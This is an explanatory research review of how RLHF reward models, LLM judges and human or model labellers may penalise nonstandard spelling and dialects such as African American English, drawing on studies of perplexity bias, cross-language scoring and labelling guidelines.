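The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its reference model creates a further problem if the reward already reflects rarity. The best model under that penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. For a standard answer s and a respelled answer n to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels, leaving

log [π(s) / π(n)] = log [π₀(s) / π₀(n)] + [r(s) − r(n)] / β

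The π₀ term reflects the higher probability the reference model assigns to the more common spelling. The last term is the reward gap divided by β. If the reward gap comes partly from the rarity of the respelling, rarity affects the sum through both terms.

Suppose the reference model makes the standard answer 20 times as probable as the respelled one, a difference of 3 nats. With β at 0.1, even small reward gaps have large effects:

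| Reward gap | Predicted chance that people choose the standard answer | Odds of the standard answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 54 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 400 to 1 |

With a gap of 0.3, the reward model predicts that people are almost indifferent between the two spellings, but the chatbot would write the respelled answer about 20 times less often than it would with no gap. In this example, the reward model subtracts 0.1 points for each nat of surprisal, and β is also 0.1, so training squares the reference model's odds against the respelled answer, from 20 to 1 to 400 to 1. A smaller β would amplify the gap more.

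If the 0.3 gap reflected a real user preference, the shift to 400 to 1 would be the intended result of training. It is double counting only if the gap is left over from pretraining. The formula also describes a fully optimized model, and real training usually stops before that point. The reward model and the reference model may also come from different families, although a spelling that is rare in one company's web text is probably rare in another's.

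The size of this effect in practice is unknown. In 2025, Christian and colleagues listed the interaction between their frequency effect and the drift penalty as a question for future work. A developer could measure the effect by training two chatbots against the same reference model, one with the original reward and the other with that reward minus the part that surprisal predicts. The developer could then compare how often each chatbot writes nonstandard forms when a user asks for them.

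Dropping the penalty may not stop rarity from counting twice. If a developer has a language model write several answers and uses a reward model to pick the best, the language model rarely writes the respelled answer, and the reward model can score it lower when it does appear. With direct preference optimization, a spelling's original rarity counts only once, because the log-ratio reward divides by the reference probability.

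## Do evaluators give lower scores to text they find hard to predict?

If nonstandard writing earns lower rewards because the base model predicts it poorly, then reward models and LLM judges should generally give lower scores to text they predict poorly. Researchers have tested this mostly on standard English and on translations. In English, early studies found that LLM judges favour predictable text more than people do, but newer results are mixed. Across languages, two studies from 2026 found opposite patterns.

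### Early evidence from English

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's and human experts' ratings of 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. They grouped the summaries by rating and calculated each group's average perplexity with a GPT-3 model, the closest available substitute for GPT-4. They did the same for the articles. The table shows the results for coherence ratings.

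| Rating | Summary perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Summary perplexity, experts' ratings | Article perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Article perplexity, experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the trend was much stronger for GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to give lower ratings to summaries of hard-to-predict articles, while the experts showed no such trend. This resembles a prompt-side gap because the article is part of the input, not the text being rated.

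These averages depend partly on how often each rater uses each rating. If GPT-4 gave 5s only to a few outstanding summaries while the experts gave them freely, the summaries GPT-4 rated 5 would have more extreme averages on anything that correlates with quality, including predictability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoided this problem by grouping answers by perplexity instead of rating. They used a dataset of 33,000 chatbot conversations in which a person had compared answers from two language models. For each pair, they calculated the perplexity of both answers under the judge model and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. Then they recorded how often the judge and people each chose answer A in each bin.

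The human choices serve as a baseline because predictable answers may be better. Suppose that in the bin where answer A is much more predictable, the judge chooses it 75% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time (these figures are invented). The 15-point difference between the judge and people suggests a bias toward predictable text. The other 10 points above an even split match people's own preference for A, perhaps because predictable answers tend to be clearer.

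Four of the six judges in the main test (two versions of Vicuna, Koala and an Open Assistant model) responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, showed weak or unclear effects. In a further test, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded more strongly than people.

LLM judges favour their own answers, and Wataoka and colleagues think predictability may be the reason. A model's own answers are predictable to it (they have low perplexity), and most of the judges in the study favoured predictable answers about equally whether or not they had written them. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models, but the researchers couldn't test the explanation on it because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

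The human baseline controls only for qualities that affect judges' scores and people's scores equally. If, for example, judges give long answers more credit than people do, and long answers have lower perplexity, the judges will seem to favour predictability even if they favour only length.

### Newer tests in English

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, on 4,800 answers to chat prompts. They used ten language models to calculate each answer's surprisal per byte. For each language model, they measured how far an answer's surprisal fell below its typical value under the other nine, and correlated this difference with the reward.

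The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, though each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The researchers roughly estimate that this relative predictability accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for the stronger correlations.

This study is weak evidence about rare spellings, because the researchers subtracted the predictability common to all ten language models. A respelled answer would be hard for all of them to predict, so the subtraction would remove most of its disadvantage. The results show that reward models can favour or penalize the style of a particular language model, but they don't show how reward models treat text that is hard for every language model to predict.

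*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a counterexample involving LLM judges. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model without reasoning training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). LLM judges scored every story separately. The students chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time, while the judges scored it higher in 59 of the 60 pairs.

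The reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges. So the judges, unlike people, favoured the less predictable stories. Sentence length may explain part of this, because the judges gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But sentence length barely differed between the DeepSeek models, and the judges still favoured DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

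*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found instead that an LLM judge's scores for all 11 qualities in the study fell as its own perplexity on the text rose. The relation was moderate even for originality and novelty, where unpredictable text might be expected to score well, and weaker for surprise and creativity.

These two results are compatible because the story study compares two groups of texts. One group can have both higher perplexity and higher scores than the other, even if less predictable stories score lower within each group. The distinction between differences across groups and differences within them also matters for the evidence from other languages.

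Researchers still lack a direct comparison between the rewards from scalar-head reward models and the base models' probabilities. Christian and colleagues found that frequent words often earn higher rewards, but they leave a full comparison to future work. Their preliminary lists suggest that rewards and probabilities can differ. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the top answers to the "greatest thing" question for Google's base models, but not for the reward models.

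### Choosing between English and another language

Comparing English with other languages allows a stronger test than comparing English dialects, because the differences in predictability are probably much larger. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. They had seven LLM judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and instructed them not to consider the language.

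The researchers measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the translated answer was correct. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 70%, for instance, would have a preference of 15 points, while a judge unaffected by the language would have a preference of about zero.

The judges mostly preferred English answers to English questions, but their preferences varied when the question was in another language. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, still almost always preferred English answers. M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages, almost always preferred answers in the language of the question. Other judges preferred English answers for some question languages but not others.

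Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether predictability explains these preferences by calculating each judge's per-token perplexity on the answers. A short answer from a dataset can have high perplexity just because its wording differs from the judge's own. So they first collected the judge's reply to each question, had GPT-4.1 insert the candidate answers into that reply, and measured perplexity only on the inserted part.

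In M-Prometheus's comparisons of English and Chinese answers, less predictable answers were somewhat less likely to win. The correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). These figures may exaggerate perplexity's influence, because a judge model that has learned the correct answer will probably both assign it lower perplexity and prefer it.

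### Separating language from predictability

Zhou, Luo and colleagues used nested regressions to test whether language matters beyond perplexity. The smaller regression predicts the judge's preference, y, from the log perplexity difference Δ alone:

y = a + bΔ

The larger regression adds a separate constant for each language:

y = a + bΔ + c(language)

R² is the share of the variation in y that a regression explains. If judges prefer English only because it is more predictable, the language constants should be close to zero and adding them should barely raise R². If R² rises clearly, judges treat answers in different languages differently even when the perplexity difference is the same.

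Adding constants always raises R² a little, so the researchers used an F-test to check whether the rise was larger than chance would produce:

F = [(R² of larger − R² of smaller) / number of added constants] / [(1 − R² of larger) / (N − number of parameters in larger)]

Here N is the number of comparisons. Adding language improved the prediction most for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Zhou, Luo and colleagues conclude that perplexity doesn't fully explain the bias.

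That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the language effect is uncertain. If perplexity is an imprecise measure of how familiar a text is, the language constants will include some of the effect of familiarity that perplexity doesn't capture. The researchers acknowledge that noise in their perplexity data could cause this.

Per-token perplexity is probably least precise for languages like Yoruba. Tokenizers tend to split words in African languages into many tokens, which can make perplexity misleadingly low, as it did for Elle's Khmer translations. Yoruba may therefore be much less familiar to the judges than its perplexity suggests. A judge may also reject an answer because it can't understand it. Two of the judges did little better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language.

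### Scoring each language separately

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern, with evaluators giving higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web. Four LLM judges and four reward models scored the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, one answer at a time. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of a large web crawl was −0.81.

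The LLM judges gave answers in Hindi an average of 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which the researchers tested separately, showed the same general pattern. On average, the reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest.

The differences can be large enough to change decisions. One reward model scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. With the same cutoff for every language, that model accepted 23% of English answers to safety questions and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

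Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that evaluators apply a lower standard in languages in which they are less proficient. However, the researchers scored only the rejected answer from each pair in the benchmark. An evaluator might give these answers higher scores in Greek because it fails to detect their faults, rather than because it applies a lower standard.

Their ranking accuracy data gives this explanation some support. The table shows normalized scores averaged across the four reward models.

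| Language | Average score of rejected answers | Ranking accuracy, chat | Ranking accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.54 | 84.3% | 81.5% |
| Hebrew | 0.29 | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 84.8% | 82.5% |
| Italian | −0.07 | 92.3% | 86.8% |
| Chinese | −0.38 | 87.8% | 84.0% |
| English | −0.54 | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Accuracy was about 10 to 18 points lower in Greek, Hebrew and Hindi than in English, although Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe it as uniformly high. The relation isn't perfect, since Chinese has low scores and only moderate accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, also found that reward models chose the best of four answers more reliably in higher-resource languages.

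The score difference also varies by task, as one would expect if evaluators miss faults. The gap between Greek and English is about twice as large for safety questions and deliberately tricky chat questions as for ordinary chat. The faults in bad answers to those questions may be harder to recognize or more serious.

Scoring the good answers too would help decide between the explanations. Both good and bad answers should score higher in Greek than in English if evaluators have lower expectations in Greek, but only the bad answers should if evaluators miss faults.

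Translation could also have improved some of the bad answers by smoothing out clumsy wording. Zhou, Resck and colleagues say professional human translators produced the benchmark's translations, while Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark as machine-translated.

### Is it surprisal or the number of tokens?

Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested whether uncertainty explains the higher scores. They measured the total surprisal of each answer under the language model that each reward model was built from. Languages with higher average surprisal had higher average rewards. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the four reward models combined, and ranged from 0.35 (not statistically significant) to 0.67 for the individual models.

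They chose total surprisal because heavy splitting makes the average per token misleading. But their figures for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 suggest that total surprisal is mostly a measure of the number of tokens:

| Language | Total surprisal (nats) | Surprisal per token (nats) | Approximate number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 |
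| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 |

The last column is the total divided by the per-token average. Surprisal per token is nearly the same in all three languages, so almost all of the difference in the total comes from the number of tokens.

The per-token values are also implausibly high. A model guessing at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an average surprisal of 11.8 nats. A trained model should have a much lower one, so 33 nats per token is probably a calculation error. The totals for the reward model built on Gemma look more reasonable, at 559 to 954 nats, and their rank correlation with reward was 0.51.

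If total surprisal mainly reflects token count, the study's result means that languages whose text splits into more tokens tend to receive higher scores. We would expect the opposite if splitting caused the penalty on nonstandard writing. The result doesn't show that extra tokens raise scores, though, because the languages also differ in script, training data and how well the evaluators understand them.

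The researchers also measured uncertainty without token probabilities, by having two LLM judges evaluate each answer five times and checking how much the judgments disagreed. Languages with more disagreement had higher average scores, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. But this could also happen if the judges miss faults. A judge that detects a bad answer's faults only some of the time will give it more varied scores, and a higher average, than one that detects them every time.

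### Differences within a language

Zhou, Resck and colleagues also used nested regressions. For each reward model and task category, they had scores for 100 answers in each of 23 languages, or 2,300 scores. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model on tricky chat questions, surprisal alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding language raised this to 20.5%. The larger regression had 22 more constants than the smaller one and 24 parameters in total, so

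F = (0.191 / 22) / (0.795 / 2,276) ≈ 25

which is far more than chance would produce. Language mattered much less in other cases. For a reward model built on Qwen, surprisal alone explained 21.9% of the variation on reasoning tasks, and adding language raised this only to 24.6%. Across the four reward models and four task categories, language made a significant contribution in 15 of 16 cases.

The researchers then looked at each language separately. If evaluators give higher scores whenever they are less certain, answers with higher surprisal should also score higher within a single language. The table shows how many of the 23 languages had significantly higher scores for answers with higher surprisal, followed by how many had significantly lower scores.

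| Reward model | Chat | Tricky chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (Qwen, 7B) | 3 higher, 0 lower | 23 higher, 0 lower | 23 higher, 0 lower | 2 higher, 1 lower |
| Skywork (Gemma, 27B) | 1 higher, 0 lower | 0 higher, 3 lower | 23 higher, 0 lower | 2 higher, 0 lower |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0 higher, 7 lower | 0 higher, 16 lower | 19 higher, 0 lower | 16 higher, 0 lower |
| URM (Llama, 8B) | 0 higher, 16 lower | 0 higher, 23 lower | 8 higher, 0 lower | 23 higher, 0 lower |

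On tricky chat questions, the two Llama-based models gave lower scores to answers with higher surprisal within most languages, but languages with higher average surprisal had higher average scores. Both patterns can occur together because Hebrew answers can score higher on average than English answers even if the Hebrew answers with the highest surprisal score lowest among the Hebrew answers.

The relation also changes direction between tasks. On reasoning tasks, every significant result was positive. Length may explain this, since longer answers have higher total surprisal. These reward models may favour long answers to reasoning problems, while some prefer short answers in chat. The comparisons within languages are therefore weak evidence of how a reward model would treat two spellings of the same answer.

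### Why do the studies disagree?

One study found a preference for English and the other found higher scores for lower-resource languages, although both used Aya Expanse 32B. Aya almost always preferred the English answer when it chose between two, but when it scored answers separately, its average score was lowest for English (3.84) and highest for Hindi (4.32). The choice of evaluator therefore can't explain the different findings. Neither can the difference between LLM judges and reward models, since both scored lower-resource languages higher in the study by Zhou, Resck and colleagues.

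The studies also measured surprisal differently, one per token and the other in total. The choice of measure affects how well surprisal seems to explain the scores, but not which language gets the higher score.

Seeing both answers together may increase the preference for English, much as side-by-side comparison increased dialect bias in the experiments by Kondapally and colleagues. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which LLM judges scored texts separately and still gave lower scores to texts in lower-resource languages.

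Zhang and colleagues also found a preference for English when responses were scored separately. They kept the prompt the same, translated the responses into ten languages and had reward models score each version. Two of the models favoured English. In a related test, changing only the language of a response had little effect on the scores given by the strongest scalar-head model, but a larger effect on those given by weaker ones.

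The findings more likely differ because only some of the studies kept the prompt the same. Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and Zhang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt. Zhou, Resck and colleagues translated the prompt along with the answer, and for LLM judges they also translated the scoring instructions. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare, so a reward model could give Hindi conversations higher scores without preferring Hindi answers to a given prompt.

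This can't be the whole explanation, because arbitrary differences between prompts would not necessarily favour the same languages in several reward models. LLM judges also showed a similar pattern without this kind of reward training. Using only bad answers may explain some of the rest. The choice of languages may too, since the 23 languages don't include Yoruba or Swahili, which some judges can barely evaluate.

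### Does unfamiliar text earn less?

Evaluators do not always give lower scores to text they find harder to predict, and sometimes they give it higher scores. The direction can differ between tasks, and between comparisons within one language and comparisons across languages. The high surprisal of AAE is therefore not enough to predict a lower reward, or to show that rarity is the cause if AAE does receive one.

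The rule has better support when it is limited to LLM judges comparing two answers to the same prompt. They often favour the more predictable answer, and the early English studies found that they do so more than people do. A response-side gap is based on a similar comparison, so this tendency could contribute to a penalty on nonstandard answers. The evidence is much weaker for scalar-head reward models, because Fein and colleagues removed the predictability that language models share and because most of the surprisal figures from Zhou, Resck and colleagues are doubtful.

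The results from other languages may also not carry over to dialect. The translations use the standard form of each language, and a model can recognize Hindi as a language with its own rules but may treat "buildin'" as a mistake in English. A reward model could then score Hindi conversations higher than English ones and still penalize respelled English, even if the Hindi was harder to predict.

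## Do the people who label preference data mark down nonstandard writing?

People who compare AI answers mark down spelling and grammar errors, but only slightly in the most direct experiment so far. Language models doing the same task marked the errors down far more, which matters because many preference labels now come from language models.

Preference data could lead a reward model to penalize nonstandard writing in four ways, only the first of which requires labellers to dislike it. Labellers may mark the writing down because they dislike it. The guidelines they follow may count it as a fault. Unusual spellings may appear mostly in answers that are worse for other reasons, so the reward model learns to associate them with worse answers. Or the data may contain so little nonstandard writing that the reward model has to extrapolate.

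### Judging the writer

There is good evidence that people judge others by how they speak. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) cites research on accents and prestige, including a 2010 study that found that people consider non-native speakers less credible.

For AAE, the closest evidence comes from labels of toxic language. Mire and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found racial bias in toxicity labels and automatic detectors, with AAE tweets more likely to be labelled offensive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarizes a 2022 study in which Sap and colleagues found that labellers' beliefs and identities influence their toxicity labels. This bias could enter preference data directly, because developers often ask labellers which of two answers is less harmful. A labeller who finds AAE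 offensive would tend to reject an answer that uses it.

Still, rating a tweet is different from comparing two AI answers, because readers may guess at the background of the tweet's author. Labellers know that a machine wrote the answers, so they may take "buildin'" for a malfunction or an imitation. That could make them harsher or more lenient.

### Spelling and grammar errors in AI answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how labellers react to errors in answers to 40 general questions. They had GPT-4 write several versions of each answer, including a correct one, one with spelling errors and one with grammar errors, and edited them by hand where necessary. To get the errors, they told GPT-4 to write like an advanced or an intermediate learner of English. One answer about stress begins "Whenevr feeling stressed".

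The labellers were GPT-4, Claude-1 (an early Anthropic model) and 377 crowd workers in the United States. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The table shows ratings for answers of about 100 words.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
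|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry score in different units, with 10^(−difference/400) in the formula instead of e^(−difference). Multiplying a rating difference by ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058, gives the reward gap for a reward model that matched these labels exactly. The next table shows this gap, with the predicted chance of preferring the correct answer in brackets. Wu and Aji counted a tie as half a win.

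| Error | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.29 (57%) | 0.14 (53%) | 1.55 (82%) | 1.12 (75%) |
| Grammar | 0.44 (61%) | 0.31 (58%) | 4.09 (98%) | 2.39 (92%) |

For spelling errors, a reward model would learn a gap five times as large from GPT-4's labels as from the crowd workers' labels. For grammar errors, the gap would be nine times as large. Part of the difference is noise, because inconsistent choices pull a preference toward 50% and make the gap smaller. People chose ties more often than the language models did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.08 between crowd workers and experts and 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1.

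The crowd workers also penalized grammar errors heavily relative to factual errors. Grammar errors lowered an answer's rating by 76 points, while several major factual errors lowered it by 66. The experts took off 54 points for grammar and 270 for the factual errors. A reward model trained on crowd labels like these could learn to give grammar about as much weight as accuracy.

In a second experiment, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even on language alone, the crowd workers rated the correct answers only 45 points above those with grammar errors, compared with 117 points for the experts and 855 for GPT-4. The crowd workers had probably missed many of the errors, because people who noticed them but considered them unimportant should still have given those answers clearly lower language ratings. Grammar errors also lowered the accuracy ratings,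 by 104 points among the experts and 182 for GPT-4, although these answers contained no deliberate factual errors.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about dialect. A labeller who overlooks "healty" in a paragraph of ordinary English may still notice "She be working late", or a paragraph in which every third word is spelled phonetically. The spelling and grammar versions also overlap, since the sample answer with spelling errors includes grammatical errors such as "a balance diet". GPT-4 and Claude-1 are several generations old, so current models may judge errors differently.

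### What draws a labeller's attention

The instructions given to labellers can change how much a particular fault counts. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error before giving an overall score. One checklist question was "Is the response grammatically incorrect, or does it contain spelling mistakes?"

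In the group that had used the checklist, overall scores correlated more strongly with error ratings for almost every kind of error. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed these labellers. A labelling form with a question about spelling could therefore increase the penalty on nonstandard writing, even if the form doesn't tell labellers how much spelling should matter. But the experiment couldn't confirm this for spelling, because only about 1% of the texts had spelling or grammar errors.

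The researchers also found that one fault can affect how labellers judge a response's other qualities. Labellers who saw a model's response to a different prompt correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. Misspellings could similarly make an answer seem less accurate, as the grammar errors did in Wu and Aji's second experiment.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to expect labellers to mark down nonstandard writing. It argues that when each response has both strengths and weaknesses, labellers choose based on whichever feature stands out. Unusual spelling can stand out immediately, while checking a fact may take several minutes. This would matter most for heavily respelled text, since Wu and Aji's crowd workers seem to have missed many isolated errors.

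### What the guidelines ask for

Some rating instructions ask labellers to penalize nonstandard grammar. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four students rated responses from language models. Their instructions listed fluency as the most important factor and asked, "Is the language natural and free from grammatical errors or gibberish?" A student who followed this literally would mark down a sentence in African American English unless they recognized its grammar as correct for that dialect.

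Other instructions treat form as secondary. The guidelines for a trial of *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for rating translations, classify problems of "style, grammar, or word choice" as minor, and errors that significantly change the meaning or make the text hard to understand as major. Both sets of instructions come from evaluation studies, so they don't show what developers ask for when they collect training data for reward models.

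*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, was made for that purpose. Its labellers rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then stated which response they preferred. None of the checkboxes mentions spelling or grammar, but under coherence labellers could tick "contains awkward phrasing / formatting issue" and "contains style changes". A labeller unfamiliar with AAE could easily tick the first box for an ordinary AAE sentence.

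Under the style rule, labellers look for unwarranted changes "when compared to previous user and assistant turns". A labeller could see such a change in an AAE reply if the assistant has been writing standard English, or in a standard English reply if the user has been writing in AAE. The guidelines leave this judgment to the labeller. For the general part of the dataset, about 85% of labellers lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, but the published figures don't show which dialects they speak.

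NVIDIA instructed labellers for an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), to focus on substance. When the researchers used a language model to classify the labellers' written reasons, only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors. This suggests that guidance can reduce the influence of style, but it's weaker evidence about spelling. The stylistic category covers traits such as friendliness and politeness, and a complaint about spelling might count under "coherence or clarity" instead.

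### When errors signal a weaker answer

Labellers could ignore spelling completely and still produce labels that penalize it. Suppose, with invented figures, that they always choose the more accurate answer, and that 1% of accurate answers and 4% of inaccurate ones contain a misspelling. Some pairs will have a misspelling in only one answer:

- only the inaccurate answer: 0.04 × 0.99 = 3.96% of pairs
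- only the accurate answer: 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.96% of pairs

In these pairs, the misspelled answer loses about 80% of the time. A reward model that could detect spelling but not accuracy would learn a reward gap of ln(3.96/0.96), or about 1.4. A reward model that could judge accuracy perfectly would not learn to penalize misspelling, because spelling would not improve its predictions. Real reward models fall between these extremes, so the penalty should be larger on questions where they judge accuracy less reliably.

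It is unclear whether misspellings are more common in weak answers. In the texts that Hosking and colleagues collected, 0.8% to 1.4% of responses had spelling and grammar errors, depending on the model, and the model with the highest overall quality score was among those with the most errors. There were too few errors and too few models to establish a pattern. The association could be stronger in datasets that include very weak models, especially if developers label the stronger model's answer as better without having anyone compare the two answers.

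This explanation works better for typos than for dialect. A failing model may produce garbled words, but there is no obvious reason for it to produce AAE. Dialect would lose reward this way only if the reward model treated "buildin'" as similar to garbled text.

### How little AAE the data contains

Mire and colleagues estimated how much AAE was in the preference data used to train their reward models. They identified public training datasets for 13 of the 17 models, sampled up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and scored them with the classifier they also used for tweets. The average AAE score for a model's training data ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench's standard English responses and far below the 0.39 for human-written AAE.

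The classifier gives even standard text a score above zero, so an average score of 0.06 does not mean that 6% of the data is AAE. If standard answers scored 0.05 on average and AAE answers 0.39, an overall average of 0.06 would mean that about 3% of the answers were AAE, and an average of 0.05 would mean that none were. The classifier isn't precise enough to tell these cases apart, but AAE is clearly rare in the data.

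A reward model can learn very little from preference labels about forms that rarely occur in the labeled data. Its score for an AAE answer will instead depend on how it represents the text and what it has learned about answers that seem similar. This could produce a penalty, or scores that vary from model to model, as they did for human-written AAE. The shortage of AAE may also persist, because language models write most of the responses in many preference datasets. If reward models discourage AAE, the next generation of responses will contain little of it too.

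Across the 13 models, there is a weak positive correlation (about 0.26) between the training data's AAE score and the size of the penalty on rule-made AAE. If scarcity were the main cause, one might expect a negative correlation, with smaller penalties in models trained on slightly more AAE. This is a poor test, though, because all the scores are so low that the models' training data barely differs in how much AAE it contains.

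Comparing individual models is more informative. The table pairs reward models for which Mire and colleagues list the same or nearly the same preference data.

| Reward model | Base model | Preference data | d, rule-made AAE | d, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral, 7B | Mixture A | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2B baseline | Gemma, 2B | Mixture A | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| FsfairX | Llama 3, 8B | Mixture B | 0.71 | 0.05 |
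| OffsetBias | Llama 3, 8B | Mixture B plus one dataset | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The model built on Mistral had a much larger penalty than the one built on Gemma, although both were trained on the same mixture of preference data. The labels can't explain that difference, so it must come from the base model, its size or the training settings. The two models built on Llama 3 had nearly the same penalty on rule-made AAE. Two pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the labels alone do not determine the size of the penalty.

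### When a language model is the labeller

Preference labels often come from a language model. In UltraFeedback, a prominent example, the ratings come from GPT-4. At least six of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were trained on some version of this dataset. If GPT-4 treated errors in those answers as it did in Wu and Aji's experiment, the models would have learned a much larger penalty from its labels than from crowd workers' labels.

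People usually check only a small part of such data. For *Prometheus 2* (2024), a language model that evaluates other models' answers, five people reviewed 200 examples from an English preference dataset with machine-written feedback, checking whether the feedback matched the decision and the stated criteria. This check could miss a consistent bias against dialect, because the feedback and the decision would still agree.

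*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six newer open-weight models and found that all of them also favoured standard English over AAE, even when the user wrote in AAE. Grammatical features triggered the preference most strongly, which counts against token splitting as the main cause in these models. However, Google's Gemini wrote the standard English versions, so some of the preference could be for machine-written text over human writing.

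Developers sometimes build a language standard into the prompt for a labelling model. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, told the model to consider whether each answer used Chinese appropriately. This is a reasonable way to catch answers that drift into English or read like bad translations, but the model has to interpret "appropriately" and may treat regional or informal Chinese as inappropriate.

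Model-written labels make the causes harder to separate. If GPT-4 marks down a misspelled answer, the reason could be its pretraining, the human preferences it learned from or the wording of its instructions. A reward model trained on its labels would learn a penalty that looks like a labeller's preference but may come from GPT-4's pretraining text. Changing the reward model's base model would not remove the penalty, because the labels would stay the same. A fairer test would be to have people relabel the same pairs.

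### Do dialect speakers want standard answers?

Some of the penalty may reflect what users want. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students who regularly speak AAE to rate text chatbots in conversations about subjects such as healthcare and shopping. Three language models each rewrote the chatbot's lines in AAE at three strengths, which gave nine AAE chatbots to compare with one that used standard English.

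The standard chatbot had the best average rating on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE increased. The strongest versions used more than three phonetic respellings per turn, and Finch and colleagues think these came across as exaggerated and offensive. In several comments, students also said the chatbot usually sounded like a young man, although it was supposed to sound like a middle-aged woman.

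The experiment therefore shows that these students disliked AAE as language models imitate it. They might have reacted differently to natural AAE. The researchers also converted only the chatbot's lines to AAE and left the user's lines unchanged. The students read these conversations rather than taking part in them, and all attended the same university.

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among speakers of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. Three native speakers of each dialect compared two versions of an assistant's replies. The first used only the grammatical features that linguists had judged suitable for an assistant, and the second used the grammar of ordinary users. On average, speakers preferred the first version in 81% of pairs and the second in 4%. Preference for the first ranged from 53% for Indian English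 to 99% for Irish English.

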